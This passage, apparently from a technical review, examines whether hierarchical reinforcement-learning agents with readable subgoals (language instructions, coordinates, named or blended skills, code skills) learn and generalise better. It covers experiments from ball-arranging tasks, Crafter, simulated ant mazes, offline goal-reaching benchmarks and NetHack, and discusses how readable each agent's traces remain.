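In the most important control, Jiang and colleagues trained a network to compress each sentence into a code, which was a list of numbers, and then reconstruct the sentence from it. The reconstruction was perfect, so the code contained all the information in the sentence, but no part of it visibly stood for "red" or "behind".

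They then tested the agents on new instructions in two ways. In the first, they trained on a random 70% of the 600 instructions and tested on the rest. In the second, no training sentence had the word "red" in its first half, and every test sentence did. The agent could have met "There is a green sphere; are there any red balls behind it?" in training, but never the same question with the colours exchanged. These are the average numbers of instructions fulfilled per episode:

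| Form of instruction | Random split, training | Random split, new | "Red" split, training | "Red" split, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Codes | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random behaviour | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The agent kept 40% of its performance on the "red" test when it used sentences and 10% when it used codes. These results come from small networks from 2019, and the absolute scores matter less now than the difference between the rows.

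The codes kept some of the structure of the sentences they replaced. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked why a code that preserves the whole sentence should count as non-compositional, and Jiang and colleagues concede in an appendix that it may still be compositional to some degree. Their table supports the reviewer. On the random split, the agent with codes fulfilled 5.78 new instructions per episode, more than 25 times the random score. If the codes had been arbitrary, the agent could not have interpreted new ones, so similar sentences must have received similar codes, which the agent could use to some extent.

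The same reviewer pointed out that the sentences passed through a recurrent network trained with the policy, while the codes went in directly. This difference may explain some of the gap. The codes also did badly on the training instructions, so the experiment doesn't separate how hard the codes are to learn from how well they generalise. Still, 40% against 10% is a large difference in how much performance carries over to new sentences, and the shared words are the most natural explanation.

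### How far readability and generalisation go together

If that explanation is right, the sentences are readable and generalise well partly for the same reason, which is that both a reader and the low-level policy benefit from the small vocabulary of about 50 words. Anyone who knows the words can read all 600 sentences, including those the agent has never encountered. If the subgoals were 600 codes instead, a person would have to watch the agent carry out each one to learn what it meant.

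But readers also need to know the words already, whereas this network, as described, learns what "red" means from rewards. If someone consistently replaced every word with a made-up one, such as "red" with "dax", the agent should learn just as well, but the reader would need a glossary. Jiang and colleagues didn't run this experiment, which would separate the effect of the shared parts, which help both the agent and the reader, from that of the familiar vocabulary, which helps only the reader.

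The "red" test also shows one way sentences can mislead. Instructions such as "There is a red sphere; are there any green balls behind it?" are as clear to a person as any others, but the agent fulfilled them at well under half its usual rate, and a reader could not tell this from the wording.

The advantage of shared words is also limited to the low level. The high-level policy has 80 outputs, one per sentence, and treats each as a separate item, so numbers would work just as well there, as two of the reviewers pointed out. In a preliminary experiment, a high-level policy that generated its sentences did about as well as one that chose from a list. As with the Minecraft agent, only the messages between the levels are in words, although Saulières puts this work in a group where labels or natural language "explicitly" represent the policies.

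Anyone with access to the simulator can tell whether a sentence came true by running the truth check after its five pushes. Failures are probably common, because the agent needed about 4.7 pushes per fulfilled instruction on average in the tests above, so some instructions must have taken more than five. Jiang and colleagues expect readable subgoals to make it "easier to recognize and diagnose failures". This is plausible, but they don't report testing it.

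### Who supplies the sentences

The designers wrote the check. The simulator records which ball is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind which other ball, and each sentence comes with a small program that looks up the answer. The designers also chose sentences that describe relations between pairs of balls, which suits the first task, a list of ten such relations. The designers had therefore done much of the work of breaking down the task before training began. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction set gives the agent "a substantial amount of pre-defined structure".

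Later work has relaxed parts of this setup. Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, let people describe subgoals in their own words while solving tasks in a simulated 3D world. Their agent outperformed both imitation of the experts and hierarchical learning from scratch. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to write the hindsight instructions, so nobody has to list them in advance. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots, labelling each attempt with an instruction inferred from what the robot accomplished. Unlike the lookup program, a model can mislabel what happened, and each wrong label trains the policy to associate a sentence with the wrong behaviour.

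Subgoals that don't match the environment can be worse than none. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a poorly matched hierarchy can slow learning, and *SCOPE* (2025) gives an example from a text game in which a language model supplies the subgoals. An agent without subgoals succeeded 28% of the time. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the item names in the subgoals with other items, the subgoals would still have been readable, but the hierarchical agent's success rate fell to 9%.

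### Language subgoals in a crafting game

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of language from that of hierarchy. It uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with 17 goals such as "collect wood". The high-level policy is Mistral 7B, a pretrained language model that takes a text description of the scene and picks a subgoal. The low-level policy is a much smaller network that takes the image and picks actions. The two learn together, and once the low-level policy can reliably reach a goal, that goal becomes a skill the high-level policy can call.

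They compared this agent with three others. POAD uses the same language model without a hierarchy, so it picks every primitive action itself. FuN is hierarchical, but its subgoals are vectors. BOSS has both a hierarchy and language, though its language model doesn't learn. These are success rates after 250,000 steps:

| Goal | HERAKLES | BOSS | FuN | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (trained) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
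| Collect 4 woods (new) | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Make wood pickaxe (trained) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Make wood sword (new) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two agents with both language and hierarchy retain much of their ability on the new goals, and the two that lack one or the other lose nearly all of it. POAD is by far the best at making a pickaxe but never makes a sword, which requires the same preparation and a different last action. So language alone was not enough here, even with a pretrained model whose training text presumably covered swords.

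This broadly confirms the 2019 result, but it is weaker evidence on how subgoals written in words compare with subgoals written as codes. FuN differs from HERAKLES in its high-level policy as well as its subgoals, since it uses a small network with none of Mistral's training. The sword result also varied a lot between the five runs (standard deviation 0.37). The designers still supplied the list of goals and the check for whether the agent had reached each one.

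HERAKLES's traces show less of how the agent completes a task as it learns. Early in training, an agent with the goal "collect wood" calls "go to tree" about ten times per attempt, mixed with single moves and an occasional "chop tree". Later, the low-level policy has learned the whole sequence, and the high-level policy just calls "collect wood". The trace then repeats the instruction, and the steps a reader could once follow are inside a neural network. Carta and colleagues encourage this by penalizing high-level decisions, since an agent that makes fewer of them is more efficient.

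## Simulated four-legged robots: is the hierarchy what makes learning fast?

In the Minecraft and ball-arranging experiments, the hierarchical agents learned faster than the flat ones, but they also had help that the flat ones lacked, such as a penalty for impossible phrases or a program that checks whether a sentence is true. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what gives hierarchical agents their advantage. They started with hierarchical agents that far outperformed flat ones, then changed one thing at a time.

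They start from a standard result about Markov settings, in which the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. If the agent can observe that whole state, some flat policy that decides afresh at every step is optimal. A flat policy may need memory to copy a particular hierarchical policy exactly, but a different flat policy without memory can do at least as well. A hierarchy therefore can't beat the best flat policy, so any benefit must come from helping the agent find a good policy.

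### Four tasks and four explanations

The agent is a simulated four-legged robot, usually called the ant, whose primitive actions are torques at its joints. It has to learn how to walk as well as where to go. There are four tasks:

- AntMaze: walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor.
- AntPush: reach a target after first pushing a block out of the way to the right.
- AntBlock: push a small block to a target.
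- AntBlockMaze: do the same in a maze.

Nachum and colleagues tested three hierarchical methods. The best was HIRO, which had failed on Jiang and colleagues' ball tasks. Every ten steps, HIRO's high-level policy picks a subgoal, which here is an x-y position relative to the ant. The low-level policy earns more reward the closer it gets to that position. The second method added hindsight relabelling to HIRO, and the third was an options method in which the high-level policy picks one of five low-level policies by number. After 10 million training steps, the hierarchical methods could perform well on these tasks, while the flat agents had made almost no progress.

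Such a gap has four common explanations. Two depend on high-level choices lasting several steps, and two depend on those choices being "semantic", meaning they correspond to something in the task, such as a place to go.

- Temporal training: credit assignment is easier because the high-level policy makes only one choice every ten steps.
- Temporal exploration: an agent that sticks with a random choice for a while gets further. If it picks a new random direction at every step, it typically ends up about 10 step lengths from its start after 100 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it gets about 32 step lengths away.
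- Semantic training: it may be easier to learn what follows from "two metres to the left" than from a set of joint torques.
- Semantic exploration: random variation in where to go takes the ant to new places, while random torques mostly make it twitch.

Semantic training is the explanation most relevant to interpretability. If it were the main reason hierarchical policies learn quickly, the choices that people can read would also be the easiest to learn from, so a hierarchy designed for performance would also be readable.

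### Separating training from exploration

HIRO's high-level policy picks a new subgoal every ten steps while the agent collects experience, and it learns from ten-step stretches of that experience. Nachum and colleagues made these two lengths separate settings and varied each while keeping the other at ten.

For training, it mattered that the stretches were longer than one step, and this was crucial on AntMaze and AntPush, but lengthening them further brought no clear improvement. For exploration, the length made no difference on AntMaze, but longer-lasting subgoals tended to do better on the other three tasks. Yet even an ant that got a new subgoal at every step often made some progress, unlike the flat agents, so how long each choice lasts explains only part of the gap.

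To test whether subgoals make learning easier ("semantic training"), the researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. HIRO trained as usual, while the shadow agent trained on batches that were 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. The shadow agent therefore had access to what HIRO found by exploring, but still had to learn everything in terms of joint torques. If subgoals made learning easier, it should have fallen behind HIRO.

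Some shadow agents also used multi-step rewards, a technique that needs no hierarchy. Like many reinforcement-learning agents, these learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s. Ordinarily, the agent corrects this estimate using one real reward plus its own estimate for the next state. With multi-step rewards, it uses c real rewards before falling back on its estimate:

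Q(s_t, a_t) ≈ R_t + R_{t+1} + … + R_{t+c−1} + γ Q(s_{t+c}, π(s_{t+c}))

With c = 3, the best value in these experiments, information about a reward moves back three steps per update instead of one.

The shadow agent with multi-step rewards matched HIRO on three of the tasks and did slightly worse on AntMaze. Multi-step rewards alone were not enough, since a flat agent that had them but did all its own exploring made no progress. Nachum and colleagues conclude that semantic training has a negligible effect, and that temporal training matters only because it introduces multi-step rewards. The conclusion fits the evidence, although the shadow agent depended on a hierarchical agent to explore. The experiment shows that a flat policy can learn these tasks from good experience, but leaves open whether a flat agent can get that experience by itself.

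### Exploring without a hierarchy

They then tried two ways for flat agents to explore on their own. Both used multi-step rewards.

Explore & Exploit trains two flat agents, one to maximize the task reward and the other to reach goals. At regular intervals during data collection, a random draw picks which agent acts next, with an 80% chance for the reward-maximizing agent and 20% for the goal-reaching one. The goals come from a random, drifting process unrelated to the task. Both agents learn from all the collected experience.

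In Switching Ensemble, five flat agents all learn to maximize the task reward without subgoals, and a random draw decides which one acts for the next stretch. The agents presumably differ enough in what they have learned so far that switching between them produces varied behaviour.

Both flat methods performed about as well as the hierarchy, HIRO, except that Explore & Exploit fell short on AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble fell short on AntPush. At least one flat method therefore did about as well as HIRO on each of the four tasks. Switching every few steps almost always worked better than switching at every step, which supports temporal exploration. The success of Explore & Exploit also supports semantic exploration, since heading for places helped even when the places were random.

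These agents are arguably not entirely flat, since an agent that switches between policies at random has something like a high-level policy that never learns. But this does little to defend the usual hierarchy, whose high-level policy is supposed to help by making good choices.

In another experiment, Nachum and colleagues merged the separate networks for HIRO's two levels into one network with several outputs, and performance dropped. Performance also dropped when they merged the networks of the two flat methods, so some of the advantage of having two levels may come from having two separate networks.

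Jong, Hester and Stone, whom Nachum and colleagues cite, also found in 2008 that options mainly helped exploration, and only when the options were specially designed. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues likewise attribute their hierarchical agent's gains in the game NetHack to exploration rather than long-term reasoning. Better exploration could also account for part of the difference between the Minecraft learning curves, since the flat agent there had only primitive actions to explore with.

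Nachum and colleagues tested a few designs, all with high-level choices of fixed length, on four tasks with the same robot. They point out that they did not test transfer across tasks, so their results are evidence about whether hierarchical policies learn faster, but not about generalisation.

### When there is nothing to explore

Exploration can't explain every success of hierarchy, because hierarchical policies also do well in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without exploring. In offline goal-conditioned learning, the recordings contain no rewards, and the agent has to learn from them how to reach any state from any other.

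*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) examines why HIQL, a leading hierarchical method, does so well at reaching goals. In a large maze with the simulated ant, HIQL succeeds about 90% of the time, while GCIVL, a flat policy that learns in a similar way, succeeds 16% of the time. HIQL doesn't use multi-step rewards to learn its value function V(s, g), which estimates how good state s is for reaching goal g. It trains both levels of its policy with this same function.

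The original explanation for HIQL's success is that distant goals give a weak signal for choosing actions. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. From d steps away, the value is then −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), and a step in the right direction improves it by γ^(d−1). With γ = 0.99, the improvement is 0.91 when the goal is 10 steps away, but only 0.007 when it is 500 steps away. A small error in the learned value function can easily hide a difference of 0.007, so a flat policy can't reliably learn which actions are good. The hierarchy makes the differences larger at both levels, because the low-level policy has a nearby subgoal and the high-level policy compares states many steps apart.

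To test this explanation, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy, judging its actions by progress toward a generated subgoal instead of the final goal. Its success rate in the large maze rose to 55%, so the weak signal explains much of the gap but apparently not all of it. They attribute the rest of the gap to the data. A recording is likely to contain good actions for reaching the place where the robot was 25 steps later, because the robot did get there, but it is much less likely to contain a good route to a distant goal. HIQL's low-level policy trains only on nearby goals, so most of its examples are good.

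### Flattening the hierarchy

Neither of these advantages requires the agent to pick subgoals while it is running. Zhou and Kao's method, SAW, uses subgoals only during training:

1. Learn the value function V(s, g) from the recordings.
2. Train a short-range policy, π_sub(a | s, w), to reach states a fixed number of steps ahead (25 in the mazes, 10 for a robot arm).
3. Train a flat policy, π(a | s, g), partly by copying the short-range policy.

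For the copying, the algorithm takes a state s from a recording and the state w that came 25 steps later. If w is closer to the goal g, then the right action for reaching w is probably also right for reaching g, so the flat policy should act as the short-range policy would. If the recorded robot was walking the wrong way, the flat policy should mostly ignore the example. The training objective, which the algorithm maximizes on average over the recordings, is:

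e^(α A(s,a,g)) log π(a | s, g) − e^(β A(s,w,g)) D(π(· | s, g) ‖ π_sub(· | s, w))

In the first term, A(s, a, g) estimates how much the recorded action a helps reach g, and the policy learns to imitate the more helpful actions. In the second, D measures how much the two policies differ. The weight on D depends on A(s, w, g) = V(w, g) − V(s, g), the progress made by reaching w. With β = 3, a subgoal that makes progress of 0.5 gets a weight of 4.5, about twenty times the 0.22 given to one that causes a setback of 0.5.

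When training is over, only the flat policy is needed.

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, improved on SAW with a version called S²AW. Its flat policy copies the short-range policy's actions and also how those actions change when the state changes slightly. These are success rates in percent on a standard set of simulated tasks:

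| Task | Ordinary flat (GCIVL) | Hierarchical (HIQL) | Flattened (SAW) | Flattened (S²AW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 16 | 91 | 90 | 93 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 65 | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2 | 49 | 46 | 57 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 12 | 35 | 39 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 36 | 6 | 40 | 57 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Robot arm, drawer, window and buttons | 42 | 38 | 63 | 74 |

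SAW and HIQL perform almost equally well in the large mazes and when a robot arm has to work from camera images. In the giant mazes, where a humanoid may need up to 3,000 steps to reach its goal, SAW's flattened policies clearly outperform HIQL. The comparison with GCIVL is harder to interpret, because SAW uses extra network layers taken from HIQL that were critical in the ant and humanoid mazes.

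The hierarchy does not always help. HIQL does worse than the ordinary flat policy with two cubes. In a small button puzzle, another flat method, GCIQL, solves 95% of cases, compared with 12% for HIQL and 15% for S²AW.

SAW drops the high-level policy, but it still learns from subgoals and from a policy trained to reach them, so it keeps much of what makes a hierarchy useful in training. This table therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from hierarchy.

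### Where the hierarchy still wins

*Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (Koirala and Fleming, 2025) flattens the hierarchy in a different way, with more mixed results. It trains a single network to pick a subgoal, to act on a subgoal, and to produce in one pass the action that those two steps together would lead to. At run time, the network uses only the one-pass method. Across 16 sets of maze recordings, its average success rate was 54.4%, compared with 50.9% for HIQL.

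That average combines two kinds of robot with different results. Half of the tasks use a simple point that moves around the maze, and on these the flat policy averages 55% and HIQL 40%. On the eight tasks with the ant, HIQL averages 62% and the flat policy 54%, and the flat policy does not beat HIQL on any of them. HIQL's lead is largest, at 67% to 40%, in a large maze where the agent has to stitch together pieces of different recordings. Koirala and Fleming acknowledge that doing without an explicit hierarchy may hurt performance on very long tasks.

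SAW's published maze results include no stitching datasets of this kind. Zhou and Kao expect methods that generate their own subgoals to do better than SAW when the recordings contain only poor routes, because SAW can use only subgoals that some recorded robot went on to reach.

The strongest evidence for keeping the hierarchy comes from much larger datasets. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps for each of four very hard tasks. All four standard flat methods failed completely at one task, in which a robot arm has to arrange eight cubes, and enlarging one method's network to 591 million parameters was not enough to master it. Multi-step rewards helped flat policies considerably on many of the tasks, as in the ant experiments, but on the eight-cube task it was hard to score above zero without a hierarchical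 policy. Only the researchers' own hierarchical method, SHARSA, achieved non-trivial results on all four tasks.

One of their comparisons comes close to isolating the effect of the hierarchy. A flat policy and a two-level policy both imitate the recordings, using the same technique. The two-level policy did significantly better on some tasks, including the eight cubes. Neither policy explores or learns a value function, so those can't explain the difference. Park and colleagues suggest that the correct first move toward a distant goal is complicated for one network to learn because it can depend on the layout of the entire maze, and that choosing a subgoal and then moving toward it are two simpler problems.

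They did not test a flattened policy like SAW's, so this study does not show whether the hierarchy has to remain at run time. The ranking may also depend on the amount of data. On the three-cube task with the standard, much smaller datasets, Zhou and colleagues report success rates of 2% for SHARSA and 30% for S²AW.

### What happens to the readable subgoals

HIRO's subgoals are fairly easy to read, because someone could draw each one as an arrow on a map and see where the ant is supposed to go next. In AntPush, the arrows should lead to the right, then to the target, though they wouldn't show that the detour is for moving a block. In AntBlock, the subgoals describe only the ant's position and leave out the block it has to move.

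According to the shadow experiment, these readable subgoals were not what made learning easier. A flat policy with good experience and multi-step rewards learned almost as well without them. Coordinate goals helped with exploration, but random ones were enough on three of the four tasks, and a reader would learn nothing about the agent's plan from random goals.

In the offline tasks, the best-performing hierarchical policy doesn't have readable subgoals either. HIQL's high-level policy outputs a learned code of ten numbers. It could instead output a full description of the target state, which a person could draw, but Zhou and Kao found that HIQL then learned nothing useful in the giant mazes. A designer who wants a readable trace there has to find a way to make the codes readable or accept a much worse policy.

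An ant with a flattened policy such as SAW's may take the same route through the maze as one trained with HIQL, but it never chooses an intermediate place to go. A separate subgoal generator could run alongside the policy and display its output. Koirala and Fleming's network could even produce a subgoal itself, since it learned to do so in training. But the flat policy's action doesn't depend on that subgoal, so the display would be a post-hoc interpretation. It might be plausible and often correct, but it could also show a left turn while the ant goes right.

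In a conventional hierarchy, the subgoal determines where the robot goes, even when the subgoal is bad. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists this as a weakness, because the low-level policy "blindly executes" toward mistaken subgoals. But it helps someone find out why a robot walked into a dead end, since a subgoal in the dead end shows that the high-level policy made the mistake.

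This works only if the low-level policy's actions depend on its subgoals, and Zhou and colleagues show that training can weaken that dependence. When given a series of ideal nearby subgoals, policies that had learned by imitation did much worse if their training had included distant goals. This is because a distant goal often gives little information about the next action. If the goal is to have three cubes in their final places, there are up to six orders in which to move them, so a recording's final state doesn't show which cube the arm should pick up first. The policy learns to rely on the current state and give less weight to the goal, even when the goal is near. In a hierarchy, a low-level policy trained this way would have a visible subgoal that only weakly influenced its actions.

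They measured this by calculating how much a policy's action changes when each part of its input changes slightly. In a task with three cubes, they plotted how sensitive the policy was to each cube over time. With SAW, the sensitivity was spread over all three cubes, and the arm failed at the first stage. With S²AW, it was concentrated on the cube the arm was moving at each stage, and the arm completed the task. The pattern was the same when they ran the calculation on a scripted perfect solution, so it doesn't merely reflect one policy's success and the other's failure. Such a plot is a partial substitute for a trace, because it shows which cube a flat policy is responding to but not where the policy will put it.

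## NetHack: named skills against blended ones

In the ant mazes, the best hierarchical agent's subgoals were lists of ten learned numbers that nobody could interpret. Matthews and colleagues' NetHack agent also passes a list of numbers from one level to the other, but each of its five numbers has a stated meaning, such as how much weight to put on eating. An earlier NetHack agent used named skills instead. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much replacing named skills with blended ones helps an agent, and how much harder it makes the agent to understand.

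In NetHack, the player must descend through more than 50 levels of a randomly generated dungeon, fetch an amulet and carry it back out. One death ends the game, and games won by humans usually last 10,000 to 100,000 turns. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) count two wins by bots before 2020, although Matthews and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that, to their knowledge, only humans had ever won. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, in 37,140 turns. Ryan and colleagues' own system uses search, not a learned policy, and now finds a winning path through nearly 80% of games within five minutes.

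The two hierarchical agents are far smaller than Astra and do not get close to the amulet. They are useful because they differ mainly in the commands the high-level policy can issue.

### One reward per skill

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) presents the earlier method, SOL. The designers write one reward function for each skill. The main NetHack experiment has two skills: "Score", which earns reward for points in the game, and "Health", which earns reward for regaining hit points. The high-level policy picks a skill and one of eight durations, up to 128 steps, and learns from the game score alone. Each skill learns to maximise its own reward as if it would run for the rest of the game.

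In TreasureDash, a small test task, the agent has 40 steps in a hallway with gold on one side and a staircase on the other. Each piece of gold is worth 1 point, and leaving by the stairs is worth 20 and ends the episode. The best plan is to walk toward the gold for 16 steps, collecting eight pieces, and then use the remaining 24 to walk back to the stairs, for 28 points. SOL's high-level policy learned to call "Gold" for exactly 16 steps and then "Stairs", so a reader can see the whole plan in its skill calls. The other agents scored 20 to 23 points.

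Henaff and colleagues also separated the effect of the hierarchy from that of the extra rewards, which the Minecraft and ball-arranging experiments did not do. They trained four agents on NetHack for 30 billion steps:

- a flat agent that learned from the score;
- a flat agent that learned from the score and health rewards added together;
- a hierarchical agent with two skills but only the score as reward;
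- SOL, with two skills and a reward for each.

The first three ended up about equal, and SOL did clearly better. So the two levels helped here, but only in combination with rewards that people had chosen. Henaff and colleagues suggest that adding the health reward to a flat agent doesn't help because it discourages fighting and exploring even when the agent is healthy.

Older hierarchical methods were too slow for this experiment. HIRO processed 55 steps per second on the same hardware, so 30 billion steps would have taken it about 17 years. The flat agent processed 50,000 steps per second, and SOL processed 43,000 with a network only 3% larger.

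### When "Health" means fighting

On average, the two skills do what their names suggest. Over 500 games, the agent gained more points and lost health while "Score" ran, and it regained health while "Health" ran. The high-level policy also called "Health" more often when the agent was badly hurt, as a reader would expect.

But at experience level 1, it chose "Health" in 96% of its calls. Henaff and colleagues watched some games to find out why. While "Health" is running, the agent doesn't look for monsters but still fights the ones that attack it. It therefore stays near the top of the dungeon, gains experience from weak monsters, and switches to "Score" once it is strong enough to go deeper. This is sensible play, but someone who saw only "Health" in the trace would think the agent was resting when it was training for later fights.

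A skill's name accurately describes the reward used to train it, which is not quite the same as its behaviour. Henaff and colleagues also measured how much the skills' action choices overlap, from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully redundant). The overlap was 0.02 for "Gold" and "Stairs" in the hallway, and 0.39 for "Score" and "Health" in NetHack.

### The price of a short list

Matthews and colleagues, who include Henaff, argue that a short list of skills limits what the agent can do. They borrow a result that Ronan Fruit and Alessandro Lazaric published in 2017. It concerns regret, which is the reward an agent loses, while learning, compared with playing optimally from the start:

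Regret(M, A, T_m) = Regret(M_Ω, A, m) + T_m × (V*_M − V*_MΩ)

M is the game played with primitive actions, and M_Ω is the same game played through a set of skills Ω. A is the learning algorithm, m is the number of skill calls so far, and T_m is the number of primitive steps those calls took. V* is the best achievable value in each version. It makes most sense as an average reward per step, since the formula multiplies it by a number of steps.

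The first term is the loss from learning which skill to call. It is usually smaller than the loss from learning with primitive actions, because there are fewer decisions. The second term is a loss that continues for as long as no available skill matches the best behaviour. Suppose the best possible policy earns a reward of 1.0 per step and the best sequence of skills earns 0.9. However well the agent learns to choose skills, it will lose 100,000 in reward over every million steps. The second loss arises with Klissarov and colleagues' stuck door, which a ready-made door-opening skill can't open.

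(The theorem treats the skills as fixed, while both NetHack agents are still learning theirs. It is a reason to try a richer set of skills and not a guarantee that one will help.)

### From five skills to 243 blends

The new method, Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces or HBS, uses five rewards. The agent earns them for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a dungeon level, wearing better armour, eating, and gaining experience. SOL with these rewards would have five skills. In HBS, the high-level policy instead sets a weight ρ for each reward, and the low-level policy takes the five weights as input and tries to maximise the weighted sum:

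ρ₁ × map + ρ₂ × up + ρ₃ × armour + ρ₄ × food + ρ₅ × experience

Each weight has three possible values, presumably 0, 0.5 and 1, so there are 3⁵ = 243 settings. Doubling every weight doesn't change which behaviour is best, so "map 0.5" alone is equivalent to "map 1" alone. Removing the 31 duplicates of this kind and the setting with all five weights at zero leaves 211 different blends. With 243 settings and eight durations, the high-level policy chooses from 1,944 combinations at each call, compared with 40 for SOL with five skills.

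The main goal is to reveal as much of the map as possible. Henaff and colleagues had used the game's own score, but an agent can keep raising it indefinitely by killing weak monsters on the first level.

Both methods ran for 40 billion steps, five times each, alongside flat agents. HBS was behind at first, overtook the others at about 5 billion steps, and finished with the highest score. Matthews and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of the usual claim that hierarchies learn faster. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so the scores reflect play on unfamiliar levels, though these levels come from the same generator as the training levels.

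HBS was also the only agent that regularly visited both early branches of the dungeon. The plain flat agent seems to have learned always to go down, so it never went back if it missed the entrance to the Gnomish Mines, a side branch. A flat agent with a constant bonus for going up learned to go back for the mines but rarely got far down the main branch. HBS found a later branch, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next best agent, but still in no more than about 6% of games, according to Matthews and colleagues' graph.

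SOL, the more readable agent, did best with only two named skills. It got worse when its designers increased the number to five, while HBS generally improved with the same additions. The likely reason is that each SOL skill has to be a sensible way to behave for a while. Pursuing only better armour for 128 steps probably isn't sensible, but giving armour a little weight during exploration, as HBS can, does no harm. In smaller tasks, Henaff and colleagues had found that useless skills slowed SOL down without lowering its final performance. In NetHack, the five-skill version still scored lower after 40 billion steps, though only by roughly a tenth.

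### Looking ahead, or looking around?

Designers often expect a hierarchy to help an agent plan far ahead. Matthews and colleagues tested this by varying γ, the discount factor for later rewards. An agent effectively looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so its horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 2,000 when γ is 0.9995.

The flat agent steadily improved as γ rose to 0.9995, then collapsed at higher values, so distant rewards evidently matter in NetHack. For HBS, the researchers kept the low-level policy's γ at 0.999 and varied only the high-level policy's, in runs of 8 billion steps. This made little difference, and HBS with a high-level γ close to 0.99 still beat the flat agent at 0.9995. That γ gives the high-level policy a horizon of about 100 steps, shorter than its longest calls, so its success can hardly come from long-range planning. The low-level policy had a longer horizon, about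 1,000 steps, but the flat agent's could be at least as long.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from exploration, in line with the 2019 ant experiments. The evidence for this half of the conclusion is weaker, because it rests mostly on ruling out planning and on HBS's improvement with more rewards. Nobody trained a flat agent on the experience HBS collected, which was the most informative test in the ant experiments.

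The researchers also view HBS as an automatic tuner of bonuses. A designer who adds bonuses to a flat agent has to pick one set of weights for the entire game, while HBS changes the weights as it plays. Trying every fixed combination would have required 81 settings, with five runs each and more than 10 billion steps per run, so they tested only each bonus alone and all of them together. An untested fixed blend might bring a flat agent closer to HBS.

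### What the blends cost a reader

Matthews and colleagues did not measure interpretability, but their design supports a fairly safe inference that blended skills are harder to interpret than named ones.

If a line of SOL's trace is "experience, 64 steps", a reader will guess that the agent is going to fight. The corresponding line from HBS might be "map 1, up 0.5, armour 0, food 0.5, experience 1, for 64 steps". These weights could easily mislead a reader into thinking that experience matters twice as much as going up, because the rewards have different scales. Before weighting, going up one level is worth 100 and a point of experience is worth 4. With these weights, going up is worth 50, so the agent would need more than twelve points of experience to make up for passing by the stairs. The reader has to know the scales and how easily the agent can get each reward from where it stands.

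Watching the agent helps less with blended skills, since there are 211 blends to learn instead of five skills. If the high-level policy mostly used ten blends, an observer could watch and name those ten, but the paper doesn't report which blends the policy chose. To test this directly, researchers could show people traces from both agents and ask them whether each agent will fight or avoid the next monster.

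However, skill names can mislead. SOL's high-level policy had no skill for cautious training, so it used "Health" for that. A blend could have put weight on both health and experience, which would be harder to read at a glance but more accurate. HBS's weights are still far more readable than HIQL's codes, because each weight refers to something a player would recognise.

### Skills written as programs

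In SOL and HBS, the low-level policy is a neural network, so how it carries out a request is hidden. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) replaces that network with ordinary code. Its library, CodeHack, has 78 skills for NetHack, each a Python program with a name such as "explore", "fight_melee" or "emergency_escape". A language model acts as the high-level policy and picks the next skill. Anyone can read the "explore" program to see how it works and when it stops, for instance when the agent unexpectedly loses health.

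Cupiał and colleagues compared three sets of choices: primitive actions only, skills only, or both. The same software kept track of the map and inventory in all three cases. These are averages over 14 language models without any training on the game:

| | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
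| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

In this comparison, the most readable option also performed best and cost the least per game. Exploration during training can't explain this result, because there was no training. People who knew the game had already written 78 programs that play parts of it competently, and the cost per game excludes their work.

The researchers then trained two small models with reinforcement learning. For the same number of training updates, the models with skills gained 7.2 times as many dungeon levels as those with primitive actions. As in the Minecraft experiment, comparing by updates favours the hierarchy, but the models with skills also improved faster in wall-clock time.

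The standing loss from the regret formula shows up in individual games. In one, a vault guard demanded that GPT-5 drop its gold, but the library had no skill for that. After several useless calls, the model used primitive actions to drop the gold and walk out, then went back to "explore". In another, it called "fight_ranged", but the program did nothing, so the model threw a javelin with a primitive action. A trace of skill names would show a ranged fight at that point. Because the skill is a program and not a neural network, someone could read it to find out why nothing happened, but not why the language model had called it.

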